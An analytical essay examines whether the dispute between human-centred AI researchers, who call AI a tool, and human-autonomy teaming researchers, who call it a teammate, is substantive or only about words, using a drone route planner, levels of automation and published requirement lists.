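# Is the dispute over AI as a tool or a teammate about substance or about words?

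## The two camps and the words they use

Researchers who study how people work with AI systems disagree about what to call those systems and whether the name matters. One camp, known as human-centred AI, treats an AI system as a powerful tool that a person operates and is responsible for (the tool view). The other camp works in human-autonomy teaming, the study of people and autonomous systems that depend on each other to reach a common goal. This camp holds that designers should treat some AI systems as teammates, meaning members of a team with people but not their equals (the teammate view). A third position is that the two camps agree on everything that matters for a design and differ only in the metaphor they use (the wording-only view).

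Xu (2026) notes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that the argument over AI as a tool or a teammate persists. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a review of decision-support research around it in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, and the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on it, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

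A program that plans routes for a survey drone could be described as either a tool or a teammate. An operator marks an area on a map, the program works out a flight path that allows for battery life, wind and restricted airspace, and the operator approves or changes it. One manual might describe the program as a route-planning tool with which the operator enters the area, inspects the path and launches the drone. Another manual for the same code might describe it as a planning teammate that shares the job of covering the area safely, proposing a path and flagging doubtful weather, while the operator has the last word. Both manuals describe the same buttons, but the second adds a shared goal, a pair of roles and something close to a duty to warn the operator of problems.

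*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a maintenance-warning system reimagined as a teammate. The system would join the staff meeting, justify its warning and propose solutions, and the staff would negotiate which competences to give it, such as coordinating the repair date. People would still make the final decision. Because the example changes both the system's description and its behaviour, it can't show what the word "teammate" contributes by itself.

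### Who is in each camp

The clearest classification of the field comes from human factors, the discipline that fits machines to the people who use them. In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, McCarthy (2024) sorts researchers by whether they speak of tools, teammates or joint activity.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is the best-known advocate of the tool view. He says designers should build "supertools". The operator of a supertool previews what it will do, selects and starts an action, then manages the execution. The drone planner fits that pattern easily. McCarthy also quotes Sarkar, who argued in 2023 that nobody talks about a carpenter collaborating with a hammer. Citing Shneiderman, McCarthy describes the tool view as a minority position.

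The teammate view has no comparable figurehead. McCarthy names Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University and Mica Endsley, who chaired the committee behind the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). Researchers who use the word set very different conditions for it. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that machines could not be teammates, because teammates must, among other things, share mental models, put the group's needs above their own and trust each other. McNeese and colleagues (2018) and Chiou and Lee (2021), as McCarthy combines them, require only that a system make decisions or act within some domain, respond to novel problems, and be able to coordinate and cooperate. The drone planner fails the stricter test but may pass the looser one if it can find its way around a storm that nobody foresaw and fit its plan to the operator's. If two people disagree about whether the planner is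 a teammate because they apply different tests, they are using the word in different senses, and that part of the dispute ends once they say which test they mean.

In *Tools or Teammates?*, McCarthy (2023) put the question to colleagues in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Cooke replied that machine teammates are better thought of as another species than as people, and that calling a machine a teammate does not mean it is in control or human-like. Others in this camp point to search-and-rescue dogs. Dog and handler have quite different abilities and depend on each other, and the handler stays in charge. According to McCarthy, critics of the tool view complain that its advocates switch from "teammates of humans" to "human teammates" and then attack the second idea, which few people hold.

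The joint-activity researchers would rather drop both "tool" and "teammate". Joint activity is work in which people and machines depend on each other's actions, and these researchers judge it by how well the people and machines perform together. The approach builds on David Woods's 1985 idea of a joint cognitive system. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University, who is now developing it, told McCarthy in the 2023 exchange that "tool" is a dangerous word too, because it hides how a machine that draws inferences from data changes the thinking of the person working with it. Such a machine, he argued, can frame the problem, help or hinder the person in noticing an event, and add to the work of coordination. McCarthy illustrates joint performance with a 2019 study by Duros and colleagues, in which chemists working alone were right about 66% of the time, the machine alone about 72%, and the machine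 with human intuition guiding its data-gathering about 76%. The gain over the machine alone was about four points on one kind of task, and McCarthy concedes that few such cases have been measured.

These groups overlap more than their labels suggest. Joint activity is a way to analyse work, while "tool" and "teammate" are metaphors for designing one part of it, so a researcher can combine joint activity with either metaphor. McCarthy, for example, adopts the joint-activity framework and finds the teammate metaphor more compelling within it. Tool advocates also share the phrase "human-centred" with others. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) describes AI systems as teammates under human leadership, and Xu gives AI systems a dual role, as tool and collaborator, on condition that people keep ultimate authority. Some have tried to avoid choosing between the two labels. Bruni,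 Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, offer "sidekick" as a metaphor. Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University, in the exchange that McCarthy opened, found neither label very helpful and thought the real issue was whether people have an accurate mental model of what the system can do for them and to them.

### Where the words came from

The image of the computer as a colleague goes back at least to 1960. In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his working day and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a close partnership in which machines would take over such work. He contrasted this with the "mechanically extended man" of earlier engineering, in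 which the machine extended an arm or an eye and the operator supplied all the initiative. The computers of his day could solve only problems that someone had already formulated. He wanted one that could help formulate problems and find flaws in the reasoning along the way, so that a person could think with it as with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, described a similar ambition in different language. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes a system made up of a person and the tools, concepts and methods that fit the person's abilities to the problem. Engelbart saw the computer as the tool with the greatest immediate promise. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defines augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability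 to approach a complex problem, understand it and work out solutions.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the present camps to these two texts and insists that the difference between them was a fundamental architectural choice and more than semantics. This is persuasive as a history of the imagery, but it goes too far in saying that Licklider proposed a "co-equal" partnership. Licklider has people set the goals, supply the motivation, define the criteria and judge the machine's contributions, "at least in the early years", and he gives the machine a clearly secondary status in diagnosis and pattern-matching. He did expect machines to outdo the human brain at most things eventually, and he regarded symbiosis as an interim arrangement. Even so, the founder of the colleague image described a division of labour that a tool advocate could largely accept. He differs from Engelbart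 in picturing the machine as a colleague who works with the person, while Engelbart pictures it as an instrument the person uses.

The sporting term "team player" came later. Christoffersen and Woods wrote in 2002 about making automated systems "team players", and *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) turned the phrase into a list of requirements. The paper begins with what joint activity requires of people. The parties need a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings, and signal before dropping out. They must be able to predict and direct each other, and they need common ground, which is their shared knowledge and assumptions.

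The ten challenges describe what a machine would have to do to meet such demands. One is to signal when it is having difficulty, as a team player would. An aircraft's automation can compensate for ice on a wing without any outward sign, so the crew learns of the problem only when the automation nears its limit, and then takes over late and abruptly. Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into a Basic Compact, and that later agents might at best be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be. Woods co-wrote the paper, and both the joint-activity researchers and the teammate camp draw on it. Rayo, who wants neither label, borrowed his minimum requirements from the "team player" literature.

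### Four terms that both sides use

*Human authority* means that a person has the final say over what a system does. If the operator rejects the planner's proposed path over a school at three in the afternoon, the drone stays on the ground.

*Directability* is the degree to which one party can change what another is doing. For example, when a rescue helicopter appears, the operator draws a no-fly box on the map and the drone turns. Some definitions also include the planner's ability to redirect the operator. Authority does not guarantee directability, since an operator who can only approve a route or abort it has the final say but very little ability to steer. Klein and colleagues describe one remedy, policies that limit what an agent may do and that people can alter during operation without changing the code.

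*Predictability* is the degree to which one party can foresee what another will do. If the operator expects the drone to fly home when its battery falls to 20%, but it sometimes lands in the nearest field instead, the operator cannot plan around it. Flight management systems have similarly left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. More intelligence does not always solve the problem, because an agent that adapts to its operator may, as Klein and colleagues point out, become harder to predict.

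*Interdependence* means that each party needs something from the other to do its own part well. The planner has no record of the crane that went up this morning until the operator enters it, and the operator doesn't know how far the drone can get against the wind until the planner computes it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues made interdependence central to their approach to design in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, a paper about machines that function less like tools and more like teammates. Of the four terms, interdependence most affects whether "team" sounds natural. Even so, usage of "team" is unsettled. The glossary of the National Academies report uses a 1992 definition of a team as two or more *people*, but its entry for "teammate" includes animals, robots and software.

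### A scale for who decides

Engineers had a way to describe how people and computers divide control long before the present argument. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels, adapted from an earlier list by Sheridan and Verplank. (McCarthy mistakenly credits the levels to Shneiderman, who is a critic of the scale.) At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, and at level 3 it narrows them to a few. At level 8 the computer acts and informs the person only if asked, at level 9 it informs the person only if it decides to, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Designers of shared work face the hardest choices at the middle levels.

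| Level | What the computer does | The drone planner at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | Displays a single route, which the operator may fly or ignore |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Displays a route and launches when the operator presses a button |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Launches in thirty seconds unless the operator cancels |
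| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Launches, then reports the route |

The important break is between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is away answering the telephone and doesn't respond, the drone stays on the ground at level 5 but launches at level 6. At level 7, the operator can't object before launch and can only do whatever is still possible once the drone is in the air.

Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. One system can therefore have a different level of automation for each function. The planner might gather weather data without human involvement but wait for approval before every launch.

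Two limits of the scale matter for the dispute. It has a single dimension, so more control for the computer means less for the person, a trade-off that Shneiderman rejects. It also covers who decides but not what the parties need from each other, which the teammate camp cares about most. The scale doesn't distinguish tools from teammates, so a planner at level 5 is at level 5 under either manual.

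Suppose Shneiderman and Cooke write the planner's specification together. They choose level 5 for launches and level 6 for small corrections in flight. They agree on every line, including what the operator can change, what the planner must display, when it must give warning and how it hands over control. One of them then titles the document "route-planning tool" and the other titles it "planning teammate". Is there anything left to dispute?

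On the wording-only view, the two parties disagree only because they use a word differently. Anyone who rejects this view has to show either that the parties would disagree about some line in the specification, or that calling the planner a tool or a teammate has effects of its own. The choice of word might change how operators treat the planner, what engineers put into the next version, or whom investigators blame when a drone comes down on a road.

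## The case that only the wording differs

People in both camps have published positions close to the joint specification for the drone planner. The tool camp mainly fears that a machine teammate will end up in control, and the teammate camp has conceded nearly everything on that point.

### What the teammate camp grants

The National Academies committee, working for the Air Force Research Laboratory, defends the word "teammate" at length but also holds that people should generally have authority over the AI system. Its ethical reason is that people are legally and morally responsible for their actions, and its practical reason is that people work better when they stay engaged. The committee rejects the idea that being on the same team makes a person and a machine equal in capability, responsibility or authority. Members of an infantry squad, for example, are a team but hold different ranks.

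The committee writes that researchers on human-AI teaming generally accept that the human should be in charge. One of the four works it cites for this is by Shneiderman, so it counts its best-known opponent as agreeing with it about authority. The committee also uses both words for the same systems. It begins its summary by describing AI as a tool in which the military is investing, and in the next sentence it asks that the system work well as a teammate. This may be loose drafting, but it would be odd if the committee thought "tool" and "teammate" named two kinds of machine.

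The National Academies committee doubts that a human-AI team will outperform people or machines working alone unless the people can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. Shneiderman could accept all four as requirements for a supertool.

Xu and Gao (2024), in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, try to reconcile the two camps. They accept the objection that a machine must not take control from a person, and they answer it by treating teaming as one way to build human-centred AI. Human-centred AI requires that people lead with ultimate authority and that the system augment their abilities. Xu and Gao call teaming an opportunity to put human-centred AI into practice.

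Xu and Gao's worked example is the automated car. At present the driver often has to supervise a machine that does most of the driving, and they consider this role unsustainable. They propose that the driver and the car maintain a shared understanding of the road and pass tasks back and forth as conditions change. The human leads the team at least up to level 4 of the car industry's scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full autonomy). Even at level 5, a person remains the final controller in an emergency, perhaps over a remote link. Xu and Gao also recommend "shared responsibilities" between driver and vehicle. Responsibility is a separate matter from authority, and a tool advocate might object to sharing it.

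In the 2023 exchange that McCarthy opened, Xu described the forthcoming article and said he was not sure the reconciliation would work. He had talked with Shneiderman and collaborated with him to promote human-centred AI, but he reported that Shneiderman remained strongly against the teaming metaphor, so only one side has offered the reconciliation.

Nancy Cooke went further in the same exchange, quoting *From Teams to Teamness*, an article she and her colleagues published in 2023. They deny that a machine teammate is in control or human-like, and argue that designing a machine to work well as a teammate can make it *more* human-centred. Designers can then draw on decades of research into how teams form, divide their work and improve. If that is right, teaming is a means to the end Shneiderman wants, and the camps disagree at most about how to reach it.

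### What the tool camp grants

Shneiderman concedes a good deal about what machines may do, but he has not accepted the word "teammate". In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he writes that computers are not teammates, collaborators or "co-active partners". He uses the last phrase to answer Johnson and colleagues' 2014 work on coactive design.

His central proposal is to measure human control and automation separately instead of trading one for the other. He plots them on two axes and, for most difficult tasks, aims for the corner where both are high. A phone camera is high on both. The software sets the aperture, finds the focus and steadies the image, while the user composes the picture, chooses the moment and can tap the screen to move the focus.

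But he does not want high human control everywhere. An airbag or a pacemaker has to act before anyone could intervene. He also warns against "excessive human control" and approves of ignition locks that test a driver's breath and interlocks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air. One of his examples is a pump for patients in severe pain. In the best version, the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more medicine, sensors and machine learning help determine the dose, and the pump prevents an overdose. The patient directs the treatment but can't override the pump's overdose limit.

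The National Academies committee, drawing on earlier work by Endsley, lists several ways to combine people and AI in a team. In one of them, the AI system limits what the human can do. The committee describes this system as a teammate in a limiting role, while Shneiderman describes the same machine as an interlock on a device. This is better evidence for the wording-only view than any joint declaration about human authority, because the two sides agree on an exception to that authority.

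Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, moves closer still by endorsing "shared control", in which people control some features of a task and the computer handles others. He also accepts that a machine may have control over short periods while people keep it over longer ones. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles and point their own antennas and solar panels, while controllers on Earth choose the destinations and deal with broken equipment. In an airliner, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, and ground controllers and airline managers make decisions hour by hour.

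In McCarthy's exchange, Cooke defined a team as members who are unlike one another, depend on one another, work toward a common goal and have different roles and responsibilities. The rover and its controllers seem to fit that definition. If Shneiderman approves of the arrangement and Cooke would call it a team, they seem to disagree only about the name.

The two camps also use the word "tool" for different things. To explain why a tool is not a teammate, the National Academies committee cites a soldier's gun, helmet and map, none of which has capabilities that interlock with the soldier's own. Shneiderman's examples of good design include pumps that calculate doses and cameras that find the focus. Shneiderman never claimed that helmets are teammates, and the committee never claimed that computers are partners like people, so a defender of the wording-only view can say that each side has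 refuted a position the other does not hold.

In his 2026 review of human-centred AI, Xu writes that Shneiderman's approach does not rule out teammate metaphors, provided that humans remain the final authority. That would nearly end the dispute if Shneiderman had written it himself, but it is Xu's interpretation of Shneiderman's 2022 book. Because Xu proposed the reconciliation with Gao, his statement repeats the teammate side's offer and does not show that the tool side has accepted it.

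### The requirements side by side

Someone can have the final say over a machine without being able to steer it, so the wording-only view holds only if the camps also agree on more detailed demands. Both camps have published lists of their demands.

Shneiderman's Prometheus Principles are six rules for interfaces. An elevator illustrates most of them. The button lights up to acknowledge the request, a display shows the car's progress from floor to floor, and a tone sounds when it arrives. He adds audit trails, which are detailed records, like those from an aircraft's flight recorder, that people can use to study failures and near misses. The table combines the principles and audit trails with points from his 2022 essay and with the supertool cycle of previewing an action, starting it and managing its execution.

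The teammate side of the table uses the ten challenges that Klein and colleagues published in 2004, numbered in parentheses. Three of them correspond to observability, predictability and directability, the central properties of Johnson and colleagues' coactive design. A row counts as matching if a feature that satisfied one camp would also satisfy the other.

| What the design must provide | Tool side | Teammate side | Result |
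|---|---|---|---|
| A view of what the system is doing | Continuous display, progress indicators, completion reports | Make status and intentions obvious (5); observability | Matching |
| A way to start, redirect and stop it | Initiate and manage execution; rapid, reversible actions; human override | Accept direction (4); directability | Matching |
| Little extra work from using it | Lower workload, no annoying disruptions | Keep down the costs of coordination (10) | Matching |
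| A basis for foreseeing what it will do | Preview; predictable behaviour | *Mutual* predictability (3); predictability | Partly matching |
| Plans that a person can shape | Users form, express and revise their intent | Collaborative planning (8) | Partly matching |
| Attention to the right thing at the right time | Alerts for tired or distracted operators | Take part in managing attention (9) | Partly matching |
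| A response to what the person does | Feedback that acknowledges each user action | Observe and interpret people's signals (6) | Partly matching |
| A model of what the person intends | None listed | Model others' intentions and actions (2) | Missing on the tool side |
| Discussion of what the goal should be | None listed | Negotiate goals (7) | Missing on the tool side |
| A commitment to the joint work | None listed | Enter a Basic Compact and maintain common ground (1) | Missing on the tool side |
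| A record for later review | Audit trails | None listed | Missing on the teammate side |

Three rows match, four match in part and four have a gap. The matching rows include the demands most directly related to safety, that a person can see and change what the machine is doing. Even there, the match depends on whose definition one uses. Klein and colleagues ask that the agent accept direction, while Johnson and colleagues let the person and the agent direct each other.

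In the rows that match only partly, Shneiderman asks that the machine be clear to the person, and Klein and colleagues also ask that the person be clear to the machine. On the seventh row, for example, the drone planner would satisfy Shneiderman by confirming that the operator had drawn a no-fly box. To satisfy Klein and colleagues, it might also have to detect that the operator has redrawn the same box three times and probably isn't getting the result he wants.

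Other lists from the teammate literature come closer to Shneiderman's. The National Academies committee reports five conditions for meaningful human control, none of which depends on the idea of a team. Boardman and Butcher drew them up for a NATO working group in 2019. The person must have freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

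The committee also cites three tenets for human-autonomy teams from work at NASA. One is that the operator directs how tasks move between person and machine. Shneiderman similarly writes that in successful systems people can choose how much automated help they want. Another is that the automation should make clear what it is doing and why, which matches his demand for a comprehensible machine. Only the third, two-way communication about the mission's goals and reasons, clearly goes beyond his list.

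One reply a defender of the wording-only view can make about the gaps is that a camp may leave out a requirement without opposing it. Nobody in the teammate camp objects to audit trails. Klein and colleagues were asking what a machine must do during the work, and an audit trail helps people examine it afterwards. Shneiderman doesn't discuss modelling the user, but writes approvingly of thermostats that use machine learning to fit a household's schedule, so that omission can be read the same way.

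The second reply is that the three demands missing on the tool side described machines nobody could build, as Klein and colleagues conceded about the Basic Compact. The National Academies committee admits that current systems fall substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate. In McCarthy's exchange, Endsley granted, "in fairness" to Shneiderman, that very little AI acted like a teammate at the time. No specification for a real product of that period could have required sincere commitment to a shared goal, so the two camps had no such requirement to disagree about.

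This second reply works only while the machines stay limited. The committee says it kept the demanding criteria because engineers should strive to meet them. Shneiderman expects designers to do better once they stop thinking of computers as partners. A team following the committee and a team following Shneiderman might ship the same product this year while working toward different future products.

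### Practitioners who would rather not choose

Bruni and colleagues, who design software for intelligence analysts, aircraft mechanics and missile-defence analysts, found the tool-or-teammate debate "quite sterile" as builders because it ignores the real conditions of the work. They grant that it is a worthy academic pursuit because it suggests new research. But their users were short of time and overloaded with data, and needed software that took over routine chores, fitted how they already worked and didn't get in the way.

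This supports the wording-only view less than it seems to. A sterile dispute need not be a verbal one, because a dispute can be about something real and still be useless to an engineer with a deadline. Bruni and colleagues also credit their own metaphor, the sidekick, with design ideas that other approaches would not have produced. If they are right, a change of metaphor can change a product. They have an interest in this claim, since Sidekick is a trademark of Aptima, which employs two of the three authors. Their word is not neutral either. The National Academies committee quotes a 2021 passage in which Shneiderman doubts that designers can deliver a "perfect teammate, buddy, assistant, or sidekick".

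McCarthy's exchange shows similar impatience among researchers. About a dozen people replied over about two weeks in July 2023, on the message board of a group devoted to teaming among humans, AI and robots. They had chosen to join a group with "teaming" in its name, so their relaxed attitude to the word is weak evidence of how tool advocates feel.

Stephen Gilbert's contribution is the most useful to the wording-only view. He compared the labels to the names people give a guitar. A non-musician sees a guitar, while Gilbert's musician son sees a particular Gibson model built for the blues, because he knows more about what he could do with it. Gilbert wanted users of an agent to have that kind of knowledge. Citing the researcher Jessie Chen, he said the interface should show people what the agent is doing and planning, what it assumes, and the reasoning and constraints behind its plan. Either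 of the drone planner's two manuals could include all of that. Gilbert also observed that people sometimes treat their human teammates like tools, especially under time pressure.

Michael Rayo gave the view more mixed support. He set aside both "tool" and "teammate" and asked which parts of the work people and machines do together, such as detecting an event, making sense of it, responding and coordinating. An engineer can describe the drone planner completely in those terms, with no fact left over about whether it is "really" a tool. But Rayo also called "tool" a dangerous word, which implies he thought the choice of word mattered.

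Christopher Miller, who sat on the National Academies committee, agreed with Cooke that machines can be teammates and added that they can also be tools. In McCarthy's exchange, he pointed out that a lever works with him toward a common goal and has a different role from his, yet he doesn't think of it as a teammate. He suggested that the teammate idea becomes more useful as a machine grows more complex and independent. On that account, machines lie on a spectrum with levers at one end, and two researchers who both know where the drone planner sits on it may still use different words for it, in which case their dispute would be verbal. Güliz Tokadlı told the group that the dispute still takes up people's time, because peer reviewers keep asking her and her colleagues about the distinction.

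### What the agreement has to cover

The wording-only view relies heavily on a few phrases that both camps endorse, such as "human authority", "control" and "predictable". But its defenders argue that people who use different words may mean the same thing, so they can't assume that both camps mean the same thing by these phrases.

The term "human authority" is broad enough to make this a real worry. The National Academies committee cites a 2012 US Department of Defense directive that requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2020 analysis that the committee quotes explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not control of it in real time. A commander could therefore meet the standard either by approving each shot or by approving the mission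 a week earlier.

The drone planner raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. At level 6, it launches in thirty seconds unless the operator cancels. Both camps could write "the human has final authority" in the specification and still disagree about whether thirty seconds is enough, or whether treating silence as consent respects that authority at all. Boardman and Butcher's condition that the person have time to act helps, but someone still has to decide how much time is enough.

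Responsibility is a harder case. Xu and Gao put people in charge of the automated car but also recommend that driver and vehicle share responsibilities. If they mean only that each has tasks to perform, Shneiderman has little to object to. If they mean that the vehicle takes on some of the driver's duty to answer for a crash, they contradict one of his main reasons for rejecting partnership, which is to make human responsibility clear. The sentence about ultimate authority fits either reading.

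The wording-only view succeeds only if the two camps agree on the particular things a system does, not just on phrases. Its defenders have to show that both camps would accept the same delay before launch, the same rules for who may redirect whom, and the same account of who is responsible for a crash. They also have to show that the camps would agree on the three demands where the tool side's column is empty, now that engineers can begin to build machines that ask what their users are trying to achieve.

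## The case that the wording matters, from each side

Some researchers in each camp think the dispute is about more than words. Tool advocates argue that the word "teammate" leads engineers to build the wrong machines, while teammate advocates argue that "tool" leads researchers to overlook what makes shared work succeed or fail. The camps could raise these objections even if they agreed on every line of the drone planner's specification. Philosophers call a disagreement about how people should use a word a metalinguistic negotiation, and it can be substantive if the word carries expectations or habits of thought.

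Tong makes the broadest claim of this kind, that the choice between teammates and tools dictates all later design philosophies, governance structures and even research questions. That is too strong, because Xu and Gao call the machine a teammate and still put a person in charge of it. Narrower versions are more plausible, and the most developed is Shneiderman's.

### Shneiderman's two dimensions

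Shneiderman objects to the ten-level scale of automation because it assumes that more automation means less human control. He says this assumption has dominated discussion for four decades, although everyday devices contradict it. A programmable thermostat automates the heating and gives the homeowner better control of the temperature. Cruise control automates a car's speed and gives the driver better control of it.

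The two axes of his 2020 framework give four combinations.

| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low automation** | Simple devices that run by themselves, such as a clock or a mousetrap | Skills that people want to master, such as cycling or playing the piano |
| **High automation** | Machines that must act before anyone could intervene, such as an airbag | The aim for most difficult tasks; a phone camera is an example |

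Shneiderman took a long time to reach this position. In his workshop slides, *Human-Centered AI* (2021), he recalls that the first edition of his textbook, in 1986, referred to balancing automation and human control. The sixth edition, in 2016, referred to ensuring human control. He gave the talk at a workshop with "Human-AI Teaming" in its title, held for the Air Force's research laboratories.

He applies the idea to each task separately, giving five examples from the dozens of tasks involved in driving. People would mostly choose the route and set the speed. The car could do most of the parking and, in some circumstances, all of the lane-keeping. When an emergency vehicle is on the road, the driver would have full control, because the police may be giving hand signals. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, as a warning against excessive automation.

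This framework doesn't exclude teammates. Xu and Gao's automated car, with a capable machine and a person in charge, belongs in the same corner as the phone camera. To object to the word "teammate" on the basis of the framework, Shneiderman needs a further claim about how designers think. One candidate is that people usually supervise a colleague less as the colleague becomes more capable, so a designer who pictures a colleague will expect the trade-off that the ten-level scale assumes. Shneiderman (2021) comes close to saying this in a magazine essay that criticises "autonomy-first" design and calls the familiar picture of a human hand shaking a robot's hand archaic. But Klein and colleagues used the language of teams to demand that machines accept direction, so designers who use that language don't have to accept the trade-off.

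### Does "teammate" lead designers to copy people?

Shneiderman's more direct argument is about imitation. It can be set out like this:

1. Computers can do things that people can't, and they work in different ways.
2. Designers who think of a machine as a teammate tend to copy human abilities.
3. Copying human abilities wastes some of what computers do differently.
4. Designers should therefore think of the machine as something other than a teammate.

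Suppose one designer pictures the drone planner as a colleague. She might give it a name and a voice, and have it recommend one route and defend it in conversation. Another designer pictures an instrument and fills the screen with forty possible routes, coloured by how much battery each would leave. The first designer may never think of this display, because no human colleague could draw forty routes in a second. Shneiderman wants designers to use other metaphors, including the supertool and the "tele-bot", a machine that a person operates from a distance.

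He adds that people have to answer for what machines do, and that talk of partnership makes it less clear which person is responsible. He therefore argues, in a sentence McCarthy quotes, that designers should give users "powerful, but predictable and controllable devices for which they can take responsibility". His argument depends only on a risk that people will blame each other less when a machine is called a teammate. Whether they actually do is an empirical question.

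Critics usually reply that Shneiderman has confused a teammate *of* humans with a *human* teammate, and their standard counterexample is working dogs. A dog that finds explosives, drugs or disease is useful because its nose is unlike a person's, and nobody tries to make it more human. Its handler is also responsible for what it does. If a dog can be a teammate on those terms, a designer can think of a machine as a teammate without copying people or giving up responsibility.

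The dog example is a better reply to Shneiderman than it first appears, because the researchers who use it share most of his premises. Phillips, Schaefer and colleagues (2016), whom McCarthy quotes, studied human-animal teams as a model for robots. They concluded that fully imitating people was unnecessary and somewhat misguided, because it left out the skills that only robots could contribute. Shneiderman objects to "teammate" for the same reason. The two sides differ only over whether the word leads designers to imitate people.

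The dog example shows that a person *can* have a non-human teammate in mind, but Shneiderman's claim is about what designers usually have in mind, and some of the teammate camp's remarks support him. McCarthy reports the objection about "human teammates" but then reasons that, because people have worked in teams for roughly 200,000 years, it is natural to assume that machines need the same team skills as people. In the McCarthy exchange of 2023, Güliz Tokadlı suggested that early human-machine teams could resemble human-animal teams, and that the machines might in time adapt to the way all-human teams work. Stephanie Tulk Jesso of Binghamton University added that some social roboticists want machines to activate the brain regions that people use with each other.

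At least one speaker from within the field gives the same warning. In slides on the National Academies website, the speaker insists that an AI teammate does not imply humanness and should not interact as a human teammate would, and says that viewing human-AI teams the same way as human teams creates unrealistic expectations. The warning suggests that some people in the field make this mistake. None of this shows that the imitation produces worse machines, because that would require evidence about products.

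Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, makes a related complaint in *Can AI Make the Team?*, published in Communications of the ACM. He says that people who call AI a "partner" anthropomorphise it, and that they should treat it as a powerful tool whose input they weigh carefully. But he also says that AI has had too much influence on sentencing decisions, while some doctors discount its output too readily. If the word "partner" makes people trust AI more, it would make the sentencing problem worse but might help those doctors.

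### A strict test for teammates

In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass proposed a strict test for what counts as a team. As McCarthy summarises it, the members must share a goal, share mental models (their working pictures of the task and of each other), put the group's needs first, see depending on each other as a good thing, know and fulfil their roles, and trust each other. Machines fail the test because they lack robust mental models and have little awareness of themselves.

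The drone planner meets some of this test's criteria, but others make no sense when applied to it. It fulfils a role and arguably shares the goal of covering the area. But it has no needs to put below the group's and no opinion about depending on the operator. It also can't trust the operator in any ordinary sense, though the operator can trust it. A machine could get much better at finding routes without meeting any more of these criteria.

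This argument shows at most that "teammate" is inaccurate, and a defender of the wording-only view can accept inaccurate names. Calling a computer device a "mouse" misleads nobody. The inaccuracy matters only if people who hear "teammate" come to expect the missing qualities. Groom and Nass made a prediction of this kind, that people would find robots without humanlike mental models untrustworthy and would reject them from their teams. Researchers can test that claim about human behaviour, but the definition alone doesn't establish it.

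One reply is that the limits are temporary. McCarthy cites seven publications from 2011 to 2021 for the view that nothing in the nature of machines prevents them from meeting the strict conditions. On this view, Groom and Nass were right about the machines of 2007. The reply also doesn't answer Shneiderman's point about responsibility, which would still apply to a machine with excellent mental models.

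Another reply is that a search dog probably has no view about the value of interdependence, yet its handler readily calls it a teammate. So either the six conditions are too strict or people use the word loosely about dogs. The second is a real possibility. Heather Lum of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University spent the summer of 2023 at an Air Force base studying when machines should be modelled on animals. She said in the McCarthy exchange that the question of when an animal or a robot stops being a tool and becomes a teammate kept coming up there. If people who work with animals need to ask that, the analogy with dogs can't by itself settle the question for machines.

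### Credit for the people behind the machine

The most unusual argument on the tool side is about labour. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, points out that to collaborate means to labour together, and asks whose labour the machine's share really is. His answer runs as follows:

1. Most AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled.
2. The labels contain skill and judgement, so part of what the system produces is those people's work.
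3. Calling the system a collaborator gives the machine credit for that part.
4. Researchers should therefore call AI a tool.

Sarkar starts from ordinary software such as Photoshop, where the programmers who build it and the designers who use it are both paid and credited for their work. An AI system adds a third party, the data labeller, who often works in a poorer country for very little. He cites a *Time* investigation which found that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling the material behind ChatGPT's toxicity filters, and that the work left many of them with lasting mental health problems. In another study he cites, developers used the words "lazy" and "corrupt" to describe the health workers, farmers and wildlife patrollers who labelled their data.

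He compares this with the automat, a type of American restaurant where customers bought meals from a wall of coin-operated compartments while cooks and dishwashers worked out of sight behind it. Sarkar thinks technology companies also have good reason to hide the workers behind their products, because customers are impressed by apparent magic and investors like a business that seems to grow without hiring people.

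Sarkar says that the people he criticises adopted "collaboration" with the best of intentions, to resist the idea that machines would replace workers. By December 2022, Google Scholar had indexed more than 2,250 papers with the exact phrase "human-AI collaboration". Sarkar admits that changing the terminology won't solve the problems he describes, but he thinks it would stop some of the harm.

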